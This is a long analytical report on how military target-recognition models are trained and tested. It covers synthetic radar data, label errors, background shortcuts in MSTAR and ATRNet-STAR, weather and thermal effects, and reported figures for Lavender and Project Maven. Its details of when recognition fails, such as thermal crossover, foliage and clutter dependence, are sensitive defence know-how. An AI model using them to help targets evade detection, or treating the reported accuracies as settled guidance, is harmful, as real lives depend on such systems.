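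Later work narrowed the gap further. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) fed the same 3D models into two simulators, MOCEM and Salsa, both made by Scalian, the company where most of the team works. Networks trained on MOCEM images scored 80.6% on measured MSTAR images, those trained on Salsa images scored 86.4%, and those trained on both scored 87.9%. The vehicles, materials and training method were the same, so the difference of almost six points between the simulators came from how each approximates radar reflections. Most of the remaining T-72 errors were misclassifications as the T-62, which affected a fifth of the T-72 images.

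In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) examined how simulations approximate radar waves that bounce between the vehicle and the ground. Networks trained without these bounces scored 77.9% on measured images. Simulating the bounces on perfectly flat ground gave 79.4%, and the best of nine rough surfaces gave 86.4%. Training on all nine surfaces and averaging five networks gave 87%, without anyone having to guess which surface to simulate.

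### What simulation adds and what it leaves out

One argument for synthetic data is that it is quick and cheap to produce. Salsa produced 21,600 labelled images in about seven minutes on a single graphics card. The labels are correct by construction, and a developer can turn a turret or wet the soil without hiring an aircraft to collect new images. Variety in the training data may also matter more than realism. The 2022 networks trained on flawed simulations identified 77% of T-72s and 80% of BMP-2s, while the network trained on real images of a different individual vehicle identified 72% and 68%. The training methods also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

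The objection is that a simulation omits whatever its makers did not know to include. SAMPLE's makers list some of what their simulation lacks, including dents, dirt, rocks, plants and changes in soil. Random variation helps only with the factors a developer has thought to vary. In the 2022 experiments, the networks that later failed on measured images had all trained normally and showed no sign of the problem during training. The harm from leaving out ground bounces likewise became visible only because measured MSTAR images existed to test against, and there may be no such images of a new enemy vehicle.

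A simulated test set can leave out the same features of real data as the simulated training set. In 2026, Camus and colleagues made simulated counterparts of the 3,203 MSTAR test images, using new ground surfaces and adding disturbances to imitate the differences between simulated and real images. Networks trained on all nine surfaces averaged 93.6% accuracy on these images and about 87% on the measured ones. A buyer who had only the simulated test would have expected about half the error rate found on the measured images.

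Camus and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the few real measurements of a target seem more useful for adjusting a simulator or validating a model than as training examples. The same images cannot be used for both training and testing. The team also ran a trial with other vehicles and another radar, in which the people who made the simulated images and trained the networks never saw the measured test data. They describe the results as similar but give no figures.

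## Errors and ambiguity in the labels

The label on a simulated image is correct by construction because a programmer chose the vehicle, but in a recording from a real battlefield, someone has to decide what each object is. Evaluators treat that decision as the "ground truth" and mark the model correct when it agrees. The term is misleading because annotators often work from a few dozen pixels, and nobody can check the label by inspecting the object itself.

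### How a label is made

Armed forces publish little about how they label their own data, but the Pentagon's innovation unit and NGA helped produce one large public dataset. *xView* (Lam, Kuzma and colleagues, 2018) describes how a team labelled about a million objects in satellite images covering more than 1,400 square kilometres. Each annotator took one general category, such as trucks, and drew a box around every example in a one-kilometre square. Annotators recorded a finer type, such as "cargo truck", if they were confident of it, and otherwise used "truck". They skipped objects less than about 20% visible.

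Three rounds of checks followed. Annotators took turns reviewing one another's work, and supervisors looked for duplicates, invalid labels and unfinished areas. Experts, including professional imagery analysts, then labelled six squares from each batch themselves. A batch passed if it contained at least 95% of the experts' objects and if at least 75% of its boxes matched one of theirs. Up to a quarter of the boxes compared in an accepted batch could therefore have no expert counterpart. (Some of those would be badly drawn boxes around real objects, because a match required the two boxes to overlap by at least half of their combined area.)

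Labelling rules like these affect what a military test can measure. If a model answers "cargo truck" and the label is only "truck", the evaluator can't tell from the label whether the more specific answer is right. A rule against labelling mostly hidden objects would leave many camouflaged vehicles unlabelled, so a model would not be penalised for missing them, and finding one might count as a false alarm.

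Before a strike, armed forces are supposed to supplement imagery with other intelligence. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists steps that US forces had adopted in recent years: using several intelligence sources, having teams advise on civilians in the area, and confirming that the target is a lawful military objective. Annotators who label thousands of frames can't take these steps for every truck.

### What a second look changes

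In *Looks Can be Deceiving*, Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2026) measured how much labels change under review. Their 187 annotators, nearly all school students with about seven minutes of instruction, graded damage to buildings after hurricanes and other disasters. One reviewer checked each image, and a committee then decided the final labels.

| Image source | Approximate pixel size | Initial labels that differed from the committee's | Labels the committee changed after one review |
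|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 3 cm | Not preserved | 6.9% |
| Crewed aircraft | 15 cm | 25.3% | 14.1% |
| Satellite | 30 cm | 37.0% | 20.9% |

Trained analysts would probably need fewer corrections than students. The changes are also not proven errors, because the committee had no independent evidence of the damage. The pattern in the single reviewers' shortcomings transfers best to military work. The committee kept about four in five of the reviewers' label changes, and most of its own changes were to labels the reviewer had left alone.

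Every label in xBD, a widely used set of satellite images of damaged buildings, was given a basic check for obvious errors, but experts reviewed only a random 4% of them.

### Disagreement with no one to settle it

A sharper image can change the label. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) compared labels for 15,814 buildings that both drones and satellites had photographed after three hurricanes. The two labels differed for 29% of the buildings, and the satellite labels indicated less damage. The drone images were about ten times as sharp, but the team had no ground inspections to check the labels against, and flood damage may not be visible from above. After Hurricane Laura, officials used drone images in place of inspections, and wrong labels led them to demolish houses that the owners could have repaired.

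Military analysts have the same difficulty with smaller objects. A seven-metre tank is about 230 pixels long in a drone image with 3 cm pixels and 23 pixels long in a satellite image with 30 cm pixels. If the tank is behind enemy lines, no inspector will visit it to check the label.

Annotators disagree even about close-up video of kitchens. In the *EPIC-KITCHENS VISOR Benchmark* (2022), five annotators independently marked the same 186 images, and they were inconsistent about whether to mark 13% of the 1,422 listed objects. Reviewing the labels a second time can reduce disagreement. For *BD-SAT* (2024), a land-cover dataset of the Dhaka region, two groups labelled satellite images and then reviewed the areas where they differed, after which the highest disagreement was 4.2%. However, agreement does not show that the labels are correct, because both groups may have followed the same mistaken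 convention.

Dropping disputed examples makes a test too easy. *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation* (2013) suggests that this is because strong image features lead annotators to agree and algorithms to make confident detections. Suppose annotators agree on 80% of vehicles, and a model is right on 95% of those and 70% of the rest. Its accuracy is 90% on all the vehicles, but a test that kept only the agreed ones would show 95%.

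### What label errors do to a score

Take a model that sorts vehicles into "military" and "civilian" and is right on a share a of them. Annotators have mislabelled a share e of the test images, and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's. The model agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong, so:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

For a model with 95% accuracy and labels that are 10% wrong:

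0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86%

Even a perfect model would measure only 90%. Differences between models also shrink, by a factor of 1 − 2e, so a 99% model would measure 89.2%, and its lead over the 95% model would fall from 4 points to 3.2. An evaluator who knows e can undo the damage:

a = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

With more than two classes, an incorrect prediction and an incorrect label often differ from each other, so measured accuracy drops slightly further, to 85.5% at worst in this example.

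The assumption that the mistakes are unrelated is often doubtful. The same people, following the same instructions, usually label both the training and the test images. If they take every truck under a tarpaulin for a military one, the model will learn to do so too, and the test will reward it. Let c be the chance that the model repeats a wrong label. With two classes:

measured accuracy − true accuracy = e(2c − 1)

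The table keeps e at 10% and assumes that the model is right on 95% of the correctly labelled images.

| Chance that the model repeats a wrong label | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86.0% | 95.0% |
| 50% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| 90% | 94.5% | 86.5% |

An evaluator sees only the measured accuracy, so they would choose the worst of these models. Keeping the test images out of training does not prevent this, because the labels in both sets reflect the annotators' habits.

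Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found label errors in ten common public test sets. They used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and showed flagged examples to five crowd workers each. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five supported it. The error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the ten sets. It was about 6% in ImageNet's validation images, which researchers commonly use as a test set, and an estimated 10% in QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. The true rates could be higher, since the workers checked only examples the algorithm had flagged.

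Correcting the labels did not change the overall ranking of models. On the mislabelled examples, however, larger networks reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones and matched the corrected labels less often. The small network ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the share of originally mislabelled examples in the ImageNet test rose by just 6%. A defence buyer with noisier labels could therefore pick the wrong model without seeing any problem in the scores.

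### Labels that depend on law and intelligence

Anyone with a clear enough view could confirm a perceptual label such as "truck" or "tank". Status labels such as "combatant" and "military facility" depend on what a person does, or on who uses a building and for what. Under the law of armed conflict, an object can become a lawful target through its nature, location, purpose or use, and a picture is poor evidence of the last two. A school can lose its protection when soldiers turn it into a barracks and regain it when they leave, though its roof looks the same throughout.

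For status labels such as "civilian" or "fighter", the probability of a label given an image, P(y | x), can stay far from 0 or 1 however good the image is. Suppose 30% of the pickup trucks in a district carry fighters and all of them look alike from above. An image model can then reach at most 70% accuracy, by answering "civilian" every time. If a model scores 95% on these trucks using images alone, something is wrong with the test. Perhaps the annotators guessed from appearance, and the model learned to guess the same way.

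### Lavender and its 90%

The best-known reported example of a status label is the one behind Lavender, a system that Israel's army is said to have used to select people in Gaza as targets. In April 2024, +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* reported that the system was designed to mark suspected operatives in the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. The account relies on unnamed sources. According to +972, the army authorised sweeping use of the system about two weeks into the war, after intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found it 90% accurate at identifying affiliation with Hamas.

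Because the sample came only from people the system had selected, this figure is a precision and gives no indication of how many militants the system missed. Sampling noise is a minor concern, at about 3 percentage points either way for a sample of 400. If the 90% held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them had no such affiliation. (How common militants are in the population also matters a great deal for this kind of scoring.)

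The definition of a correct identification is a bigger problem. Hamas also ran Gaza's civil administration, and a job there does not by itself make someone a lawful target. Suppose one in ten of the people who passed the check was affiliated with Hamas but not a fighter. Only 81% (0.9 × 0.9) of the people the system identified would be fighters, while the reported accuracy would still be 90%. If the checkers relied on the same intelligence as the system, they could also have repeated its mistakes, which would raise the measured accuracy.

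Later checks would probably not have exposed such errors. An officer told +972 that verifying a target took a few seconds. Common Dreams, a US news site that summarised the investigation, says the check was to confirm that the person was male.

The Israeli military disputes the account. In a statement to the Guardian, quoted by The Conversation, it said that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" and that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims without access to the army's systems. Even if Lavender is only a database, it still needs a definition of who counts as an operative and someone to check its entries against that definition.

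### A school in an old target record

A status label that is correct when an analyst enters it can also be out of date by the time someone uses it. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike on a primary school in Minab, southern Iran, killed more than 100 children. A preliminary US military investigation found the United States responsible, according to The New York Times (2026). Officers at US Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school building had once been part of the adjacent Iranian base, which US forces were attacking.

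Xinhua's *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), relaying a CNN report, describes satellite images that show the school had been separated from the base. In 2013 the two shared a compound. By 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance, and in December 2025 people were playing in the yard. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst noted the change in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the record.

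The databases carried warnings that analysts had to update the Iranian records before use. Two sources told CNN, in a report carried by Egypt Independent, that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency".

Accounts differ on what part AI played in the strike. In March, Newser summarised a report that blamed human error rather than AI. According to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, Bloomberg later described an internal Pentagon review, still unreleased in September, that listed overreliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence, old images and staff cuts. The evidence that a record was outdated is much stronger than the evidence that a model misread the building.

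The same record would also have corrupted a test. If evaluators had scored a building classifier against the target database in January 2026, they would have marked it wrong for using the fence and the children to classify the building as a school, and correct for classifying it as a military facility.

Such errors accumulate if nobody updates the records. If 2% of sites change use each year and none changes back, the share of wrong labels after t years is:

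e = 1 − 0.98ᵗ

After ten years, about 18% of the database entries are outdated. A model that is correct for 95% of the sites, with mistakes unrelated to the outdated entries, would score about 79% against the old labels. A model that merely reproduced the database would score 100% but be correct for about 82% of the sites.

Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Testing such a tool requires recent labels from sources outside the target database, such as new imagery or public records of schools.

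## When a model recognises the background instead of the target

Even with correct labels, a model can get the right answer for the wrong reason. In a well-known story, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks among trees. In the version that Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus published in 1992, the network passed a test on photographs held back from training but failed on new pictures of the same woods. Someone then noticed that all the photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

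The tank story is probably untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an inquiry into its origin, found many versions but no primary source. The versions differ on the decade, the number of photographs and whether the tanks were in sun or cloud. *Detecting Tanks*, another such inquiry, considered a widely used image collection as a possible source but ruled it out because the story was already in print in 1992.

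The most likely origin of the story is a question from the early 1960s. Laveen Kanal's group at Philco-Ford had built a network that recognised tanks in aerial photographs well enough that the Army classified the final reports. At about that time, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin heard a talk on such a network and suggested from the audience that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. According to the inquiry, people probably repeated his suggestion until it became known as a finding. Kanal's group was in fact interested in a processing step that removes overall brightness.

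The inquiry accepts that biased datasets exist but argues that the story exaggerates the danger. It also argues that people should cite real cases instead. A well-documented case in radar research is MSTAR, a collection of vehicle images from the 1990s.

### How a shortcut forms

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but not in deployment. Suppose a team flies a radar around a tank parked on field A, then around a truck parked on field B. In this data, the ground predicts the vehicle. Training reduces the number of wrong answers, and the model can achieve this by recognising either the turret or the grass. A test set from the same flights pairs the same vehicles with the same fields, so a model that recognises the grass scores as well as one that recognises the turret.

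A model can learn the background instead of the target even if the two are not perfectly paired. If 90% of the tank images come from field A and 90% of the truck images from field B, the rule "field A means tank" is right 90% of the time in training and testing. At the front, if each vehicle is equally likely to be on either field, the rule is right 50% of the time. If most tanks there are on field B, it can do worse than guessing.

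This is a covariate shift, and a model that had learned the turret would not be affected.

### Clutter experiments on MSTAR

All of MSTAR's scenes are flat grassland, but the height, density and wetness of the plants change how the ground reflects radar. Schumacher and Rosenbach (2004) and Schumacher and Schiller (2005) showed that several recognition methods scored well by exploiting the ground clutter that MSTAR's training and test images share, and they warned against extrapolating from MSTAR results to real conditions. Shaya (2026) recounts this work in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*

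Neural networks showed the same weakness. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues trained one on clutter alone, and it correctly identified more than 40% of the vehicles, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Also in 2018, Heiligers and Huizing mapped which pixels influenced a network that was 97.6% accurate and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicle types.

In 2020 Belloni, Aouf and colleagues, in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, took a network trained on whole images and blacked out parts of the test images:

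| Visible part of the image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 98% |
| Vehicle and clutter | 65% |
| Vehicle and shadow | 33% |
| Clutter and shadow | 27% |
| Vehicle only | 34% |
| Clutter only | 23% |
| Shadow only | 16% |

On average, hiding the clutter reduced the network's accuracy almost as much as hiding the vehicle, but results varied widely between vehicle types. The network recognised 70% of BTR-70 troop carriers from clutter alone, but only 4% of ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft guns, which it recognised 99% of the time from the vehicle alone. It also correctly labelled 97% of ZIL-131 trucks from clutter alone, although Belloni and colleagues suspect that it may have defaulted to "ZIL" when uncertain.

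When only the test images are masked, accuracy may fall partly because the network has never seen a vehicle surrounded by black. Heiligers and Huizing reported 97.2% accuracy on vehicle-only images cut out with segmentation masks. The vehicle therefore contains enough information to identify it, even though a network trained on whole images may not use it.

### How much of the decision is clutter

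Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, put a number on clutter's contribution with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. The players here are the vehicle (t), the shadow (s) and the clutter (c). The method adds the regions to a blank image in every possible order and averages how much the score changes when the clutter arrives:

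clutter's share = ⅓[v(c) − v(blank)] + ⅙[v(c,t) − v(t)] + ⅙[v(c,s) − v(s)] + ⅓[v(all) − v(t,s)]

Here v is the score when only the listed regions are visible. For example, using Belloni's accuracy figures and assuming a blank image gives 10%, clutter accounts for 33 of the 88 percentage points between a blank image and a whole one, or about 38%. The vehicle accounts for 47% and the shadow for 15%.

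Li and colleagues measured how much clutter contributed to the network's internal score for the right class, rather than to accuracy. Across eight networks, clutter's share ranged from 27% to 50%, and in four of them it was larger than the vehicle's. ConvNeXt-Tiny had the largest clutter share and also the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, so a buyer choosing by test accuracy would have picked the network that depended most on clutter.

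One cause was the ratio between the vehicle's average brightness and that of the surrounding ground, which differs between vehicle types but is similar in the training and test images of each type. When the team randomised this ratio, clutter's share fell. The larger networks still used clutter, apparently by recognising its texture, which the adjustment does not change.

### ATRNet-STAR

MSTAR is a small dataset from one kind of terrain, so one might have expected a larger and more varied dataset to remove the shortcut. Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR partly for this reason. A drone carrying X-band (9.6 GHz) and Ku-band (14.6 GHz) radars imaged 40 types of civilian car, bus, truck and special vehicle. The five scenes were a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil, though only 11 types appear in the woodland and on the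 bare soil. The published total is 194,324 images, but according to Shaya this counts each picture twice, once in each of two coordinate systems. Shaya used the 97,375 images in one of them.

The standard test divides the images at random, 70% for training and 30% for testing. A second official test uses the two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, for training and the other three for testing.

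### Background-only and target-only controls

Shaya trained separate networks on whole images, on images with a square around the vehicle blacked out, and on images with everything outside such a square blacked out. Training and test images had the same masking, so the black areas were familiar. The square was the same size for every vehicle within each experiment, to avoid revealing the vehicle's dimensions. The figures are averages over three training runs of a ConvNeXt-Small network:

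| Test images | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, standard test | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% |
| ATRNet-STAR, training scenes | 96.8% | 75.6% | 94.7% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on MSTAR and 2.5% on the 40 types of ATRNet-STAR. For the MSTAR background test, Shaya removed the central 96 × 96 pixels of a 128 × 128 image, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. Removing only the central 64 × 64 pixels gave 74.9% accuracy, barely more than with the larger area removed, so the background signal that identifies the target must extend well beyond the vehicle's immediate surroundings.

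ATRNet-STAR's vehicles are off-centre, so the position of the black square could itself have been a clue. A network given only the outline of the mask scored 5.2%, which rules this out as the main explanation.

Near-duplicate images may partly explain this. The radar recorded each view in four polarisations (combinations of transmitted and received wave direction), and the dataset stores them as separate images of the same vehicle on the same ground. Shaya trained on 28,800 of the 97,375 images. If the selection was effectively random, the chance that the training set included at least one of a test image's three counterparts is 1 − (1 − 28,800/97,375)³, or about 65%. The network could then recognise a patch of ground it had already seen.

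The controls also do not separate vehicle and background cleanly. The median vehicle fits in a box of 45 × 45 pixels, but the square used on ATRNet-STAR measures 80 × 80, so about two-thirds of a typical "vehicle only" image is ground or shadow. The "background" can also include part of the vehicle's shadow, because a truck 3 metres high seen from 15° above the horizontal casts a shadow about 11 metres long, which can extend beyond the square.

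A high background-only score shows that the background contains enough information to identify many vehicles. It does not show how much a network trained on whole images uses that information, because the score comes from a different network. The test on new scenes gives better evidence of how much the whole-image network relies on the background.

### What happened on new scenes

On scenes absent from training, the network given whole images was correct 22.8% of the time, compared with 30.8% for the network given only the vehicle. Removing the background improved accuracy in the factory, the city and the woodland. The whole-image network must therefore have learned something from the training backgrounds that reduced its accuracy in the new ones.

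Background-only accuracy fell from 75.6% on the training scenes to 6.9% on the new ones. If shadows had supplied most of the signal, some of it should have survived the move, since a truck casts a truck-shaped shadow on any flat ground. (Buildings and trees hide many shadows in the new scenes, so this is not conclusive.)

The background explains only part of the failure. Between the old scenes and the new, accuracy dropped by 74 points on whole images and by 64 points with the surroundings masked. Buildings and trees can block the radar's view of a vehicle or add their own reflections on top of it, as Liu and colleagues point out, and masking the surroundings cannot restore a blocked signal.

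Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, a foundation model (a large network pre-trained on broad data for later adaptation). SARATR-X was pre-trained on about 180,000 radar images, whereas ConvNeXt was pre-trained on ordinary photographs. SARATR-X had higher background-only accuracy than ConvNeXt, at 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR's standard test, even though radar pre-training might have been expected to direct it towards the vehicle. The two models' whole-image scores were almost identical.

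One possible reason is that SARATR-X learned by filling in hidden parts of radar images, and knowing ground texture helps with that task. Shaya did not test this explanation. On the new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8% with whole images and 26.1% with the vehicle alone. It did worse than ConvNeXt on these scenes, but Liu and colleagues found the opposite order with a different training procedure, so the ranking is uncertain. Neither experiment suggests that radar pre-training solves the problem.

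Shaya recommends publishing background-only accuracy, target-only accuracy and the mask size beside every headline score. This takes two extra training runs per test. The vehicles in ATRNet-STAR are civilian, so its figures are a reason for caution about test methods, not an estimate of how any military system would perform.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to train on the vehicle alone. This reduces accuracy only slightly on MSTAR and raised it by 8 points on ATRNet-STAR's new scenes, but the resulting 30.8% is still far too low for most uses. It also requires finding the vehicle's outline first, which is harder under trees than on mown grass, and a tight outline removes the shadow.

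Developers can also swap the clutter, placing each vehicle on many backgrounds so that none predicts the label. According to Shaya's review, Geng and colleagues reported in 2023 that accuracy on MSTAR fell to 50–60% when the clutter in the test images was changed. MSTAR includes 100 large images of ground without target vehicles, and *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) uses them to measure how clutter affects a network. But the image of a pasted vehicle still contains radar reflections that bounced between the vehicle and its original ground, and the Salsa simulations showed that these can matter a good deal for recognition.

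In *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce the background's influence without removing the background itself. They treated the background as a confounder, something that creates a misleading association between the image and the label. A second network learned to strengthen some of the first network's features and weaken others, and the training penalised wrong answers made with the adjusted features. On MSTAR's standard test, this raised the accuracy of four networks by 0.9 to 5.8 points. On other individual T-72 tanks, accuracy rose from 90.9% to 94.0%.

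These gains are weak evidence that the networks stopped using the background. The second network also learns from the vehicle labels, with no labels for which pixels belong to the vehicle, so it could strengthen a patch of grass that helps it classify the image. Dong and colleagues tested only on MSTAR, where the grass often predicts the correct label. A test with swapped clutter or new scenes would be needed to determine whether the networks still use the background.

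### When context is legitimate evidence

Discarding everything outside the vehicle's outline could make a model worse, because some of that context is useful. Belloni and colleagues note that a shadow reveals a vehicle's shape and height, and that radar waves bouncing around the vehicle carry information about its three-dimensional structure. An image analyst would also consider whether an object stands on a road or in a prepared firing position.

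Whether a piece of context is a shortcut depends on whether its link to the target will hold in the field. If vehicle and background give independent evidence for each class, the odds combine as:

odds of tank = prior odds × evidence from the vehicle × evidence from the background

In the earlier example, tanks were nine times as likely as trucks to appear on field A, so a model trained on that data multiplies the odds of "tank" by nine whenever it recognises the field. Suppose the model is shown a truck on field A, the two types are equally common, and the vehicle's appearance favours "truck" by four to one. The model then gives odds of 9 to 4 in favour of "tank", a probability of 69%. If the field carries no information about vehicle type at the front, the correct probability is 20%.

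A shadow would pass this test on most open ground, because geometry links it to the vehicle. Damp grass would fail if it only happened to be damp near Huntsville on the day someone parked a BTR-70 there. Roads and firing positions fall in between, because crews can avoid them.

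## Changes of terrain, season, weather and light

Even a model that recognises the vehicle and ignores the ground can fail when the season changes, because weather and light also change how the vehicle looks. Snow hides the hatches on a tank's roof, and fog weakens the tank's outline. These changes are mostly covariate shifts.

More training data can fix some of the resulting errors. A dark tank on white snow is easy for a person to see, so a model that misses it probably needs more pictures of tanks in snow. In thick fog, a camera may record no trace of the tank, and then further training would not help. Testers can tell these cases apart by showing the same images to trained analysts. If the analysts find the target, the image contains enough information and the model is failing to use it.

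### What each change does to an image

In a daylight camera image, a vehicle stands out from the ground through differences in brightness, colour and texture. An olive-green tank is darker than desert sand, close in colour to summer grass and much darker than snow. Snow on the tank rounds its edges and makes it closer in brightness to the ground. Dry snow interferes less with radar because it is almost transparent to waves 3 cm long, but wet snow absorbs them.

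Deciduous trees hide more of the ground from a drone in summer than in winter. If leaves are scattered at random, the share of the ground visible from straight above is roughly e^(−L/2), where L is the area of leaves above each square metre of ground. With 4 square metres of leaves, a drone sees about 14% of the ground. If the bare branches in winter count as 1 square metre, it sees 61%. A camera tilted 60° from the vertical looks through twice as much foliage, and these figures drop to 2% and 37%.

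The length of a shadow is the object's height divided by the tangent of the sun's elevation. At noon in Kyiv, a tank 2.2 metres high casts a shadow of 1.1 metres in midsummer and 7.6 metres in midwinter, which is longer than the hull of a T-72. It casts no sharp shadow under an overcast sky.

Haze dims the light from the scene and adds light of its own:

observed brightness = true brightness × e^(−σR) + A × (1 − e^(−σR))

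R is the distance to the object, A is the brightness of the haze, and σ measures how thick the haze is. The haze adds the same amount of light to a vehicle and the ground beside it, so the difference in brightness between them shrinks by the factor e^(−σR). Visibility is traditionally the distance at which this factor falls to 2%, which makes σ about 3.9 divided by the visibility. At a distance of 5 km, 61% of the difference remains when visibility is 40 km, but only 14% when it is 10 km.

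Rain adds streaks to images and darkens the soil. It also changes the clutter in a SAR image, because wet soil reflects radar more strongly than dry soil. In hot weather, rising air makes distant objects look distorted. Temperature, wind and humidity make the air's refractive index fluctuate, which degrades long-range images in both visible light and infrared (Uzun, Dursun and Akagündüz, 2022, *Augmentation of Atmospheric Turbulence Effects on Thermal Adapted Object Detection Models*).

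### When a vehicle vanishes in infrared

A thermal camera can show a parked vehicle only if the vehicle's apparent temperature differs from that of its surroundings. Metal and soil warm and cool at different rates. A steel hull may be hotter than the soil in the afternoon and colder before dawn, so their temperatures must match at some point in between. This thermal crossover typically happens once after sunrise and once around sunset. The vehicle can then blend into the background of the image, although a running engine would still show.

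How long it stays hidden depends on how fast the temperatures diverge again:

time hidden ≈ 2d / r

A model that uses thermal images can lose a vehicle around a crossover, when the vehicle and its background are the same temperature. If the model needs a difference of at least 1 °C, and the difference changes by 4 °C per hour, the model can't detect the vehicle for about half an hour. On an overcast day the difference might change by only 0.5 °C per hour, and the gap would last four hours. A test flown only at noon and midnight could miss both of the day's crossovers.

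Thermal crossover changes P(y | x), so it is not purely a covariate shift. A blank patch in a thermal image may be good evidence at midnight that no vehicle is there, but the same patch is weak evidence at crossover.

Studies of detecting people and animals give some idea of how large the effect can be. In *Adapting astronomical source detection software to help detect animals in thermal images* (2017), researchers inserted images of people and cows into thermal drone video from Britain and counted how many their software found. It found almost none near roads, which were much hotter than the fields.

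*Addressing environmental and atmospheric challenges for capturing high-precision thermal infrared data* (2018) describes flights over people posing as poachers. The ground could come close to human body temperature at solar noon and for several hours afterwards. Morning flights gave the best results, with the software detecting 77%, 81% and 100% of the people. But there were few flights, and the people hid in different vegetation each time, so the results do not isolate the effect of time of day. A parked vehicle would also follow a different daily pattern, because its temperature is not steady like a person's.

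### Maven's accuracy by theatre and weather

Project Maven's early models made mistakes with weather and terrain. According to *Point, click, destroy*, they labelled clouds as flying school buses in Somalia, and in Afghanistan they mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings.

The accuracy figures below all come from Katrina Manson's reporting, so they do not independently confirm one another. They appear in Bloomberg's podcast *Inside Project Maven, the US Military’s Mysterious AI Project* (2024), an interview she gave to The Wire China, and two reviews of her book: *Point, click, destroy* and Kraus's *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026).

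| Setting | Reported figure | What counted as success | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia, early use | Under 50% | A detection was correct (precision) | Kraus |
| Afghanistan | 70% | Not stated | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30%, "or lower" in the interview | Not stated | *Point, click, destroy*; The Wire China |
| Ukraine, before retraining | 10–30% | A "detection score", not defined | The Wire China |
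| US Army's 18th Airborne Corps | About 60%, against 84% for soldiers | Correctly identifying a tank | Bloomberg |
| Snow, cloud or a new type of object | As low as 30% | Apparently the same | Bloomberg |

The figures cannot show how much of the drop from 70% to 30% came from the jungle background, though the drop is often attributed to it. *Point, click, destroy* explains that people in the Philippines walked in front of thick green vegetation instead of dusty yellow ground, but Manson told The Wire China that the objects were different too.

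Bloomberg's 30% also covers both images with snow or cloud and searches for unfamiliar objects, so it does not measure the effect of snow alone. Several things changed at once in Ukraine, too. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (2026), Manson says that the AI was not adapted to the country, to snow or to tanks.

It is also unclear which model each figure describes. Maven's staff cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for use in Ukraine, according to *Point, click, destroy*.

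The comparison with soldiers is the most useful of these results. If both judged the same images, soldiers recognised and Maven missed at least 24% of the tanks (84% minus 60%), so those images contained enough information to identify the tank. Bloomberg gives no separate figure for soldiers in snow or cloud. That figure would show how much of Maven's fall to 30% came from the model and how much from the weather hiding the tank.

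None of the figures comes with a matching false-alarm rate. However, *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its introduction in Ukraine. If Maven searched 100 square kilometres containing 50 tanks, with a recall of 60%, it would find 30 tanks and make 1,000 incorrect detections, so about one detection in 34 would be right. If bad weather cut recall to 30% and left the false alarms unchanged, about one in 68 would be right.

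*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather shifted. The algorithm still worked, and the soldiers and developers quickly improved it across different weather conditions. They worked in 90-day cycles tied to military exercises. Probasco gives no figures, but the improvement suggests that at least part of the loss could be repaired.

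Later official statements do not show how accurate Maven has become in different conditions. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists improving the models to "meet or exceed human" performance among the objectives that Maven has helped commands with, but gives no figures for any terrain or weather. Manson told The Wire China that the team had struggled to test its algorithms, partly because it had no human baseline.

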